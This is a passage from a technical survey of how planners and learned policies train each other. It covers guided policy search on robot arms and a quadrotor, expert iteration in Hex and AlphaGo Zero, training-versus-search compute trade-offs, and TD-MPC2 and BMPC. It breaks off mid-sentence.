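$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(p)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2\epsilon_t}\,\left(\ell_{\max,t}+2\,Q_{\max,t}\right)$$

In this formula, ε*ₜ* is the largest KL divergence between teacher and student in any state at step *t*, ℓ<sub>max,*t*</sub> is the largest possible cost of that step, and *Q*<sub>max,*t*</sub> is the largest possible cost from that step to the end. So the student's cost must eventually fall if training lowers the teacher's cost or brings the two closer together.

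The bound's numerical values are of little use. For a task of 100 steps that cost between 0 and 1 each, with a KL divergence of only 0.0001 at every step, the bound allows 144 units of extra cost, although the whole task cannot cost more than 100. Montgomery and Levine call the bound very loose and report that optimizing it directly makes learning very slow. They use it to justify shrinking ε when the student falls behind. One of their rules multiplies ε by the optimizer's predicted cost reduction, divided by twice the amount by which the student missed that prediction. With a predicted reduction of 10, ε stays the same if the student misses by 5 and halves if it misses by 10.

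They tested the algorithm on a harder version of the peg task, with a simulated seven-joint arm and a tight hole in one of four positions. Only the teacher knew the hole's position. After 12 iterations, the student succeeded in 83% or 92% of cases, depending on the rule for ε, compared with 75% for the earlier algorithm of Levine and colleagues. When the student carried out the training trials instead of the teacher, it succeeded in 58% of cases. This is weak evidence that the new algorithm is better, because with four holes and three runs, the gap between 75% and 92% may be only two insertions. However, all the versions learned a task that the researchers consider impossible for the student unless the teacher adapts.

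### A teacher that samples

Most of the early teachers used a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, an LQR computes the best controller by working backwards from the last time step with matrix algebra. It doesn't generate or compare candidate plans. Real tasks don't meet these conditions, so the optimizer approximates the problem around the current trajectory, solves the approximation and repeats.

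This fails when small changes in the motion have no effect on the cost. *Path Integral Guided Policy Search* (Chebotar, Kalakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) trained a robot arm to open a door, using a cost that depended mainly on a motion sensor attached to the handle. A near miss scored about the same as a wide one, so the optimizer had no gradient to follow.

Their teacher used PI² (policy improvement with path integrals), a sampling method that averages the actions from several noisy trials with the same exponential weights as MPPI. Unlike MPPI, it runs its samples on the robot instead of simulating them. It also updates a stored controller between batches instead of replanning at every decision, so all the sampling ends with training. Engineers usually set the temperature in PI² by hand, but here it is calculated from a limit on how far each update can move the controller.

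To compare the teachers, the researchers demonstrated the motion once, moved the door five centimetres away and ran each method in batches of ten trials. PI² opened the door in half of its trials after two updates and consistently after three. The LQR version did not learn to open it in ten iterations. The test used one door position and no cameras or student network, so it only shows which teacher handles contact better.

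The student trains on the averaged actions, not the individual samples. In a simulation of a point moving to a target, the researchers tried training the network on all the weighted samples instead, but training tended to become unstable, possibly because the samples gave the network inconsistent examples. The averages leave out the alternatives the teacher tried, but they seem easier to learn from.

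A further experiment compared two students trained on different door positions. One used the same five positions throughout. After two iterations, the other switched to new random positions in each iteration and carried out the noisy trials itself. On 30 random test positions, the first student opened the door in 43.3% of attempts and the second in 93.3%. Both had PI² teachers, so the gain came from the more varied training.

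### Learning to see as well as to act

The teacher and student can also have different inputs. Researchers call anything that only the teacher receives privileged information. Levine and colleagues used it to train a PR2, a two-armed research robot, on four tasks: hanging up a coat hanger, pushing a block through the matching hole of a shape-sorting cube, hooking a toy hammer's claw under a nail, and screwing the cap onto a bottle. In most of the training, the robot's left arm held the target object while the right arm did the task, so the left arm's position gave the teacher the target's exact position. The student received a camera image and the state of the working arm, and output torques for seven joints twenty times a second.

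The student had about 92,000 parameters, yet each task took only 156 to 288 trials of five seconds, plus about 1,000 images for initial training of the vision layers. Training took three to four hours per task, most of it computation. The researchers compared this student, trained as a whole, with two whose vision layers were trained to locate the target and then kept fixed. One passed the estimated position to the control layers, and the other passed the visual features used to estimate it. The table gives success rates with the target in new positions.

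| Task | Test trials | Trained as a whole | Fixed visual features | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 24 | 100% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Shape-sorting cube | 36 | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Toy hammer | 60 | 86.7% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Bottle cap | 12 | 83.3% | 58.3% | not reported |

The position estimates were accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. Training the whole network for the task put more of the visual features on the target and the robot's arm and fewer on the background. The student succeeded less often with distracting objects in view, at a rate of 62.5% for the bottle, and tended to fail when the background changed drastically.

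About 86,000 of the network's parameters were in the vision layers, which handled image processing that the teacher never had to do. The control layers had roughly 6,000, with two hidden layers of 40 units, which leaves little room for generating and comparing whole trajectories.

### A quadrotor that doesn't know where it is

Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, applied the same idea to a simulated four-rotor aircraft. Because a poor controller can destroy such an aircraft during training, they replaced the stored local controllers with MPC, which can correct for model errors by replanning. MPC's horizon was too short to avoid obstacles, so an offline optimizer first computed a complete route around them. MPC then followed that route, with a penalty for actions the student was unlikely to take.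 The student never flew the aircraft during training.

The teacher received the full state: position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. The student received the same inputs, but with 30 laser range readings in place of the position. These readings covered the half-circle in front of the aircraft, out to five metres. The student was a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units, and it output the speeds of the four rotors.

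In one experiment, the aircraft learned to fly around a single cylinder. Each of the five training iterations used four flights from each of 18 starting positions, for a total of 360 flights of 7.5 seconds each. The researchers then tested the student in an endless forest of such cylinders, spaced about five metres apart on average. They also repeated the training with errors in the teacher's model of the aircraft. The table gives the average flight time over 20 test flights.

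| Error in the teacher's model | Student of the offline optimizer | Student of MPC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 s | 53.4 s |
| Aircraft 50 g heavier than expected | 11.3 s | 34.4 s |
| 8% speed error in the two rotors on one side | 60.0 s | 95.7 s |
| All parameters rounded to one digit | training not completed | 60.5 s |

The MPC teacher never crashed in training, while the offline teacher crashed too often to finish when it used the rounded parameters. With a perfect model, replanning made no clear difference to the student's performance. Flight times varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 27 seconds, and in a second test in a winding hallway, the MPC teacher's student did worse than the offline teacher's when the model was perfect (35.2 seconds against 46.2). The results support the claim that MPC is a safer teacher more strongly than the claim that it produces better students.

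The teacher was given its own position and the obstacle's, so it only had to compute how to fly. The student wasn't given those positions, so it also had to learn to infer what mattered for the next action from its range readings. It didn't need to recover its coordinates, since an obstacle two metres ahead calls for much the same response anywhere in the forest.

Nobody labels this information for the student. It learns the inference only as far as that helps it predict the teacher's actions. If *o* stands for the student's inputs and *u*\*(*x*) for the teacher's action in the full state *x*, regression with a flexible enough network leads to

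$$\pi(o)=\mathbb{E}\left[u^{*}(x)\mid o\right]$$

This is the average of what the teacher does across all the states that look like *o*. It is close to the teacher's action when the sensors reveal everything relevant. Otherwise, the student faces the same problem as in the toy example, and adjusting the teacher can help. A teacher with access to the full state also doesn't need to move to get a better view, so a student that only copies it gets no examples of gathering information.

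The PR2 and the quadrotor cannot run their teachers directly at run time, because the teachers' inputs are unavailable. Using a planner would first require a separate system to estimate the state. The gap between planner and policy would then reflect the quality of that system as well as the value of planning.

### After guided policy search

A drawback of privileged information is that someone has to supply the full state during training. Levine and colleagues could do this by having the robot hold the target, but they note that freely moving objects would require something like motion capture. Zhang and colleagues point out that some aerial manoeuvres won't fit inside a motion-capture space.

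Later robot work has used a better-informed teacher without adapting it to the student. In the dirt-track experiment of Pan and colleagues (2017), only the teacher had satellite positioning. The teacher stayed fixed, and the experiment used DAgger to handle the student's mistakes. This can work when the student's camera captures most of the information the teacher has, as it does on a track with visible edges. It would not work for the peg and the hidden hole, where the student needs behaviour that a fully informed teacher would never produce.

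Researchers still use fixed teachers when the planner and student have the same information and the aim is speed, as in the pendulum controller of De Baecke and colleagues (2026). Some methods that pair a network with MPPI, such as the framework of Serra-Gomez and colleagues (2026), also still use KL penalties between the planner and the network.

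## Expert iteration in Hex and Go

In expert iteration, the student makes the planner stronger. A network learns to imitate a tree search and then guides the next search, which finds better moves for the next network to imitate. Most planners in the earlier sections gained nothing from having a student. A fixed MPC planner is no better after the student is trained, and the teacher in guided policy search gives up some performance so that its student can imitate it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed expert iteration for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. DeepMind independently built the same loop into its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

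### One round of the loop

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top and bottom edges and the other the left and right edges, and whoever completes a chain blocks the opponent's. Anthony and colleagues used a board of 9×9 cells. Each round of their method has four steps:

1. The current student plays against itself, and these games supply a set of positions.
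2. In each position, a tree search guided by the student looks for something better than the student's own move.
3. A new student trains to reproduce the search's results.
4. The new student takes over as the guide, so the next round starts with a stronger search.

As in DAgger, the positions come from the student's own games. If the data accumulate from round to round, expert iteration differs from DAgger only in step 4.

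The search is MCTS, which estimates moves by simulating continuations. At each position *s* in its tree, it follows the move *a* with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}}+w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *r*(*s*, *a*) is the sum of the results, and *n*(*s*) is the total number of visits to the position. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second favors moves that the search has rarely tried. The third comes from the student, where π̂ is the probability it gives the move and *w* is a weight, set to 100. A move with a probability of 0.6 starts with a bonus of 60, which falls to 0.6 after the search has tried the move 99 times. The student's probabilities therefore determine which moves the search tries first, and the simulated results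 gradually outweigh them.

Progress in each round is limited by the planner-policy gap and by how much of the search's advantage the next student reproduces. If the gap closed completely, the search would no longer improve on the policy, and the loop would stop.

### Copying the visit counts

After a search of 10,000 simulations, the program plays the move it visited most. The simplest training target is that move, *a*\*, with the loss

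$$L_{\text{move}}=-\log \pi(a^*\mid s)$$

Anthony and colleagues instead trained the student to match the share of visits that each move received:

$$L_{\text{visits}}=-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

This loss differs from the forward KL divergence (with the planner as *P*) only by a constant that training cannot change. In a toy example, the search chooses among three moves, and two students give them different probabilities.

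| | Visits | Student 1 | Student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 5,100 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Move B | 4,700 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Move C | 200 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Chosen-move loss | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Visit-count loss | | 0.78 | 2.26 |

The search chose move A, but both students prefer other moves. Student 1 prefers B, which the search rated almost as highly, while student 2 prefers C, which the search barely explored. The chosen-move loss is the same for both students, but the visit-count loss is almost three times as high for student 2. In control, squared error has the same weakness as the chosen-move loss.

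The researchers trained one network with each loss on the same 100,000 positions. The two were about equally good at predicting the search's move, with error rates of 47.0% for the chosen-move network and 47.7% for the visit-count network. Yet the visit-count network was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Elo ratings express playing strength so that the difference between two players predicts the result:

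$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(\text{rating difference})/400}}$$

A lead of 50 points corresponds to winning 57% of games. The visit counts also suit the next round because the new search uses the student's probabilities for every move, including those the old search did not choose.

The training target takes up less than a kilobyte and records only the share of the search that went to each available move. It omits the tree of replies and counter-replies that produced those shares, which makes up most of the search.

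### Old search in the weights, new search on top

Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier, disappointing attempt to distill a tree search into a network, a 2014 experiment on Atari games by Guo and colleagues, in which the network fell well short of its teacher despite 800,000 training moves. In Hex, training the visit-count network on three further batches of 100,000 positions from its own games, as in DAgger, added 120 Elo points. The final network, choosing each move in a single pass, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had learned to imitate. That is 54%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the two were about evenly matched.

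The network has thirteen convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole board. It can't replay 10,000 simulations one after another in a single pass, but we can't tell from its results how it does choose moves. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, finds it mysterious that a network of about ten layers can amortize such a deep search (*Building AlphaGo from Scratch*, a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel).

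The researchers then used the network to guide the search. With both running 10,000 simulations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided search, a gain of about 600 Elo points. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, so an unguided search could run about twice as many simulations in the same time. An unguided search with twice the simulations won only 56% of its games against the original, a gain of about 42 Elo points.

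The network was no stronger than the search when each played alone, but the combination was much stronger than either. At each new position it adds to the tree, the guided search starts with an estimate of which moves a 10,000-simulation search would choose there, while an unguided search has no information about the position. These estimates draw on about four billion simulations from the training data. Each round of expert iteration therefore stores the results of old searches in the network's weights, and new searches build on them.

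Later rounds added a value output to the network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, so a search can judge the position without playing the game to the end. With this addition, the program generated about 7.4 million more training moves. Students from late in the run, using a single pass through the network, comfortably beat earlier searches that used 10,000 guided simulations.

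The finished search also beat MoHex 1.0, a Hex program with a hand-written theorem prover, in 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations. When MoHex ran ten times as many simulations, it still lost 59.3% of games. Anthony and colleagues did not test the stronger MoHex 2.0.

They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a network according to the results of its games. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned faster and reached a higher level. It is hard to tell from a game's result which moves were good, whereas a search can provide a possible improvement at every move.

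### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero ran the loop with about 100,000 times as much training computation as the Hex experiments, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. Its network started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move. Every position then became a training example consisting of the board, the search's visit shares π, and the game's eventual result *z*.

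The network outputs move probabilities *p* and a value *v*, and training minimizes

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)+k\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value estimate, the middle term is the visit-count loss, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The Hex program took its value targets from games that the student played without search, which required little compute. AlphaGo Zero took them from games played with search, which required more compute but reflect better play. It also added random noise to the student's probabilities for the first move of each search, so that every move could be considered, and it adopted a new network only after that network beat the current one in a match.

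The loop works only if the search improves on the network. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains why it usually does. The search concentrates its visits on moves with high estimated values, so training on the visit counts shifts probability towards better moves if the value estimates are accurate enough. The network then plays better, and its games provide better value targets for the next iteration.

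A very short search can make the student worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) points out that AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for several games, can fail to improve its network when the search doesn't try every available move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the third wins. A search with two simulations may try only the first two. The visit-count target for the winning move is then zero, and training on it pushes that move's probability from 0.1 toward zero. The paper proposes a different way of sampling moves to avoid this.

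AlphaGo Zero's search optimizes partly for a value estimate that its network has learned. Earlier programs judged a new position by playing fast random games from it. A game of Go can last 300 moves, so most branches of a 1,600-simulation search stop long before anyone has won, and the scores the search compares come mostly from the network's weights. With more simulations, more branches reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the score.

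### How much the search still adds

AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, according to the blog post *Truth From Zero* (2017). The same network had a rating of about 3,000 without search, according to an answer in the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search*, which reads the figure off a chart in DeepMind's original paper. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives a similar difference of about 2,000 points. If the Elo formula holds for a gap that large, the network alone would win roughly one game in 100,000 against the full program.

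The network is still a strong player. Its rating is only about 100 points below AlphaGo Fan's, the 2015 version that beat the professional Fan Hui using search and 176 graphics processors. The weights therefore hold a lot of playing strength gained from earlier search, and new search adds a lot more.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) measured how search size affects the strength of KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in a similar way. Its network alone rated about 2,738, around the level of a weak professional. Searching with eight simulations per move added 325 points to that rating, and 512 simulations added 1,762, which put KataGo more than 600 points above the best human player. Each doubling between those two settings added about 240 points. Weaker and stronger KataGo networks gained at a similar rate, so better training raised strength at every search size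 without making search less useful.

In Hex, by contrast, the gap narrows. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) tested networks from three stages of one training run on the 9×9 board, each with and without an 800-simulation tree search. They ran the same test on finished AlphaZero networks for two board sizes. The table combines these results with those for Go.

| Network | Simulations per move | Gain from search (Elo) |
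|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Hex, early in training | 800 | 481 |
| 9×9 Hex, about halfway | 800 | 244 |
| 9×9 Hex, end of training | 800 | 171 |
| 9×9 Hex, AlphaZero | 800 | 123 |
| 13×13 Hex, AlphaZero | 800 | 269 |
| Go, KataGo | 8 | 325 |
| Go, KataGo | 512 | 1,762 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | full search | about 2,000 |

The rating scales differ between experiments. The Hex tournaments included every possible opening move, and many of those give one side a decisive advantage, which compresses the ratings. The decline from 481 to 171 is still large, and a ceiling on playing strength probably explains much of it. Good Hex programs approach perfect play on a 9×9 board, so a search has few mistakes left to correct, whereas Go programs are not close to that limit.

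*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) fits this explanation. Its system, MuZero, searches with a model of the game it has learned. In Go, longer searches kept improving its play throughout training. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, search also played better than the network alone throughout training, but longer searches helped much less.

The gap between play with and without search also depends on how the network is trained. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested AlphaZero in a setting where it played optimally with search and considerably worse without it. Search can compensate for a mediocre network, so the network is under less pressure to find good moves alone. A modified training method called VISA-VIS reached the same level with search but produced a much stronger network. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that the network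 has learned as much from the search as its weights can hold.

Policy gradient search, the main subject of the 2019 Hex paper, makes the line between training and run time less clear because it runs a learning algorithm during play. It simulates continuations from the current position without building a tree and, after each batch, adjusts the network's last layers to make the moves that led to good positions more likely. It stores the results in a temporary copy of the weights, which the program resets at the start of each game. With the same number of simulations, it was about 20 Elo points weaker than tree search on average. A program that used it in both training and play beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273.

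### The exchange rate between training and search

More training and more search both make a program stronger, so a designer can use less of one and more of the other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other, with the rating of perfect play set to zero.

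In the main results, every program searched 64 positions per move, in training and in play. Ten times more training computation raised a program's rating by about 500 points until it came close to perfect play. Each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones then tested some of the 9×9 snapshots with searches of between 1 and 512 positions per move. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a later analysis of these data, notes that the search size stayed at 64 during training, so differences between results for the same snapshot come entirely from search at run time. For each level of strength, Jones looked for the combinations of training and search that required the least computation. Multiplying training computation by ten reduced the run-time computation needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15.

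The relationship is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If *T* is the cost of training and *s* the cost of search per move, then at a fixed strength

$$s\propto T^{-1.18}$$

because log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18. The exchange ends at a search of one position, where the program evaluates the network once and has no search left to remove. If the cost of evaluating a position stayed the same, getting from 512 positions down to 1 would take about 200 times more training.

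Jones had expected that improving play would take much less computation at run time than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. The paper's explanation is that a search at run time only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve play across all positions that might come up. This is a plausible account of the difference between direct and amortized optimization, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

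### When more training pays

Whether the exchange saves computation depends on how many moves the finished program will play. Over *n* moves, the original program costs *T* + *ns* in total. After the exchange, training costs 10*T* and search costs *s*/15 per move. The two totals are equal when

$$T+ns=10T+\frac{ns}{15}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=\frac{9\times 15}{14}\,\frac{T}{s}\approx 9.6\,\frac{T}{s}$$

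Suppose training takes as much compute as a million searches. The table gives the total compute for training and play, in millions of searches, and includes an intermediate option with three times the training. Under the same formula, that option reduces the compute per move by a factor of about 3.6.

| Moves played | Original training | 3 times the training | 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
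| 1 million | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| 10 million | 11.0 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| 100 million | 101.0 | 30.5 | 16.7 |

At ten million moves, ten times the training has only just begun to reduce total computation, but three times the training already cuts it almost in half. If the designer can choose any amount of training, the total is lowest when computation is split almost equally, with training using about 1.18 times as much as all the search at run time.

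Training in expert iteration consists almost entirely of search. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022), AlphaZero networks made about 2,000 forward passes to evaluate positions for every backward pass to update the weights. If a program plays *M* moves in training and later uses the same search for each move, *T*/*s* is therefore approximately *M*. Ten times more training then reduces total compute only after the finished program has played about 9.6*M* moves.

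Jones's longest runs on the 9×9 board had about two billion moves, so the break-even point is about 19 billion moves. Few Hex programs will ever play that many. A program that searches 100 times longer in use than in training would break even after about 190 million.

These sums include only computation. When a system must act within a time limit, like the pendulum controller in the section on MPC, extra training can be worthwhile well before the break-even point. Expert iteration also needs a lot of search during training, even if the final network will act without it.

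### Other games and larger networks

The rate of 15 for 10 comes from one game on one board. Neumann and Gros measured how strength grows with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. With the best network size for each budget, strength grew as computation to the power of 0.55 in both games. They calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex results. A program with twice its opponent's training computation would therefore win about 59% of games in Connect Four and about 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the games differ, but suggest that the rules or the network designs may be responsible. If extra training adds less strength in other games than in Hex, it may also replace less search.

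They also had fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes play each other with equal computation per move. A larger network can store more of what earlier searches found, but each evaluation takes more computation, so it can run fewer simulations. The smallest networks ran up to about 100 times as many as the largest. Strength rose with network size at first, but stopped improving beyond a certain size because the lost simulations outweighed the extra knowledge in the weights. With a larger budget per move, the improvement stopped at a larger network size.

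According to the rule fitted to Connect Four and Pentago, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small for their training compute, possibly by a factor of up to 100. The rule may not apply to Go or chess, which have larger boards and used networks with a different design. A small network can also be a sensible choice if the program has to search quickly during play.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a later paper by Neumann and Gros (2024), examines which positions the training improves most. Board games branch out from one starting position, so a few early positions occur very often and a huge number of later ones occur rarely. The paper finds that Connect Four networks estimate the winner most accurately in the most frequent positions. These are also the hardest to solve by conventional search because so much of the game remains, and the time a standard solver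 needs falls steeply as positions become rarer.

This adds detail to Jones's explanation. Training has to cover all positions, but it helps most in the common early ones. Search at run time can focus on the current position, including rare ones late in the game, where there is less left to calculate. Training and search therefore complement each other in Connect Four.

The division can also harm play. In checkers and the African board game oware, many different games lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are among the most frequent in the training data. Larger networks became more accurate in these late positions and less accurate in the more important early ones. Beyond a certain size, they became weaker players, even with 300 simulations per move to correct their mistakes.

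## Sampling planners and policies that train each other

The expert-iteration loop also works for simulated robots with dozens of joints, with MPPI in place of tree search. Several systems share a planner and a type of learned world model but train the policy differently. Comparing them shows how much the planner's contribution at run time depends on how the policy was trained.

### A planner inside a learned model

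*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced the basic design. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, made it work on 104 simulated control tasks with a single group of settings. TD-MPC2 has five trained parts:

- An encoder compresses the robot's state into a vector *z*.
- A dynamics model predicts the next *z* from the current one and an action.
- A reward model predicts the reward for that step.
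- A value function *Q* estimates the total future reward after an action.
- A policy proposes actions.

At each decision, the planner generates 512 candidate plans, each three steps long. The policy supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random variations on the planner's current plan. The planner simulates each candidate in the learned model and gives it a score:

$$\hat Q = r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3\,Q(z_3,a_3)$$

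Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the predicted rewards, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. MPPI then takes its weighted average of the 64 best plans, samples again around the result, and repeats this several times.

The value function supplies most of the score. If the robot earned a reward of 1 at every step forever, its total discounted reward would be 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The three simulated steps would contribute 2.97 of this, and the value function would contribute the other 97.03.

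TD-MPC2's policy doesn't imitate the planner. It learns to output actions that the value function rates highly, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The value function in turn trains towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(z',p(z')\big)$$

where *z*′ is the next state and *p*(*z*′) is the policy's action there. It therefore estimates what the policy would earn by acting alone, even though the planner chooses the actions during data collection.

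### Measuring what the planner adds

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's policy with its planner on three running tasks. The two performed about equally well with a simple walker. With a humanoid and a dog, which have 21 and 38 action dimensions, the planner did well but the policy alone struggled to improve.

To see what MPPI was doing in these tasks, they compared the plan it selected with the policy's *n* proposals:

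$$\Delta \hat Q=\hat Q(\text{selected plan})-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat Q(\text{policy's plan } i)$$

Suppose the policy proposes plans with estimated values of 10, 12 and 14, and MPPI finds a plan with an estimated value of 15. MPPI's plan exceeds the average proposal by 3. Choosing the best proposal accounts for 2 of that, and improving on it accounts for the other 1. Both steps happen at run time, so the difference measures how much optimization the planner still does in that state. If the difference is near zero, the planner's plan is estimated to be little better than the policy's average proposal.

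On the humanoid and dog tasks, this difference kept growing during training. The system improved, but it depended more and more on the planner. On the walker task, the planner had little left to improve.

The measure uses predicted reward, so it can differ from the planner-policy gap in actual scores. A planner tends to select plans whose reward the learned model overestimates, which inflates the measured gap. The estimates also assume that the policy takes over after three steps, whereas the real system keeps replanning.

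### Teaching the policy to imitate the planner

Wang and colleagues' remedy, BMPC, keeps the same kind of world model and planner but trains the policy to match the planner's distribution over actions. Leaving out a small bonus for varied actions, the loss is

$$L=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{MPPI}}(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

Both distributions are Gaussian, so the divergence has an exact formula. If they have the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by *d*, it is *d*²/(2σ²) for each action value. An error of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss when σ is 0.1, but only 0.056 when σ is 0.3. The loss therefore penalizes the same error more where the planner's good plans agree closely, which squared error on the action alone does not do. According to Serra-Gomez and colleagues, BMPC's public code uses the reverse KL instead. The two directions give the same value when the standard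 deviations are equal, but otherwise they can train noticeably different policies.

BMPC also changes how the value function learns. It replaces *Q* with a function *V* of the state alone, and uses the world model to compute a training target:

$$\hat V(z)=R\big(z,p(z)\big)+\gamma V(z')$$

*R* is the reward model, and *z*′ is the state the dynamics model predicts will follow the policy's action. This is on-policy learning, because the action comes from the current policy rather than a recording of an older system.

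The planner's recorded outputs also become outdated as the policy and value function improve. Earlier expert-iteration systems replanned at least 99% of the samples in every training update, which would be far too slow with MPPI. BMPC instead uses *lazy reanalysis*, which replans 20 samples once every ten updates and stores the new outputs. Each update trains on 256 samples, so BMPC replans 20 of every 2,560, or 0.8%. This adds 10–20% to training time. Replanning less often affected performance considerably, while replanning more often brought little further benefit.

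The resulting policy performed almost as well as its planner across 28 tasks. On the seven hardest, all involving a dog or a humanoid, BMPC needed an average of 90,000 steps of experience to reach a score of 795 out of 1,000, compared with 360,000 steps for TD-MPC2. BMPC solved a dog-walking task in 0.87 hours of computing time, compared with 2.03 for TD-MPC2, but took slightly longer on an easier walking task (0.43 hours against 0.40).

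The planner was useful throughout training, but the robot could nearly do without it afterwards. The gap also narrowed in 9×9 Hex, but not in Go. BMPC probably differs from Go in this respect because its planner simulates only three steps, so it can add less once the policy and value function are good.

### Where the results of search end up

The imitating policy could help the planner by proposing better plans or by giving the value function better behaviour to evaluate. Wang and colleagues separated these effects on Dog Run and Humanoid Run. Some of the versions they tested have both TD-MPC2's original policy and one that imitates the planner.

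| Version | Policy that proposes plans | Policy that the value function evaluates | Improvement over TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Imitating | Original | No |
| Variant 2 | Both | Original | No |
| Variant 3 | Imitating | Imitating | Yes |
| BMPC | Imitating | Imitating, with on-policy learning | Yes, with less data |

Better proposals alone did not improve the planner. It improved only when the value function learned from the imitating policy. MPPI can apparently find good actions for the next three steps without expert suggestions, but it cannot simulate beyond them, so it relies on the value function to estimate what happens later. Much of what earlier searches found therefore reaches the next search through the policy and then the value function.

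This experiment covers only two tasks, and it is stronger evidence about a system that keeps planning than about a policy acting alone. Still, it fits the calculation above, in which 97% of a plan's score came from the value function. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, BMPC doesn't have to run its search for each value target, because imitation already brings the policy close to the planner.

Search can hurt performance when the planner and value function are poorly matched. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, a similar system that normally acts with its policy alone. Their world models were similarly accurate, but planning lowered MR.Q's scores (a negative planner-policy gap) while raising TD-MPC2's on nearly all tasks.

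Chang and colleagues trace the problem to overestimation. The value function is trained on the policy's choices, but the planner uses it to evaluate other actions, for which its estimates are less reliable. Search then favors the actions it overestimates most. Chang and colleagues therefore train several value functions and use the lowest estimate. Suppose three value functions score a familiar action at 10, 10 and 11, and an unfamiliar one at 6, 9 and 18. The unfamiliar action has the higher average (11 against 10.3), but the planner would choose the familiar one because its minimum is higher (10 against 6). With this change, search improved results across more than 50 tasks.

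Looking further ahead does not easily remove the dependence on a value function. Chang and colleagues give an example with ten possible actions at each step, only one of which avoids a dead end. A planner that samples 1,000 random three-step plans has a 63% chance of finding the right sequence. With ten steps, the chance falls to about one in ten million, even if the model is perfect. An accurate value function would identify the right action at each step without any search.

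### Between imitation and maximization

TD-MPC2's policy maximizes estimated value and ignores the planner, while BMPC's imitates the planner. Serra-Gomez and colleagues put both into one framework, PO-MPC, whose policy *p* maximizes

$$J(p)=\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[Q(z,a)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{plan}}(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

The weight λ (not MPPI's temperature, which uses the same letter) sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the planner. Setting λ to zero gives TD-MPC2's policy update. As λ grows very large, the update reduces to imitation, as in BMPC. The full version of *Q* also subtracts the KL penalties expected at later steps under the policy.

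In a toy example, the planner's average action is 0, and the value function is highest at 1. If the value falls with the squared distance from 1, and the penalty rises with the squared distance from 0, the policy maximizes

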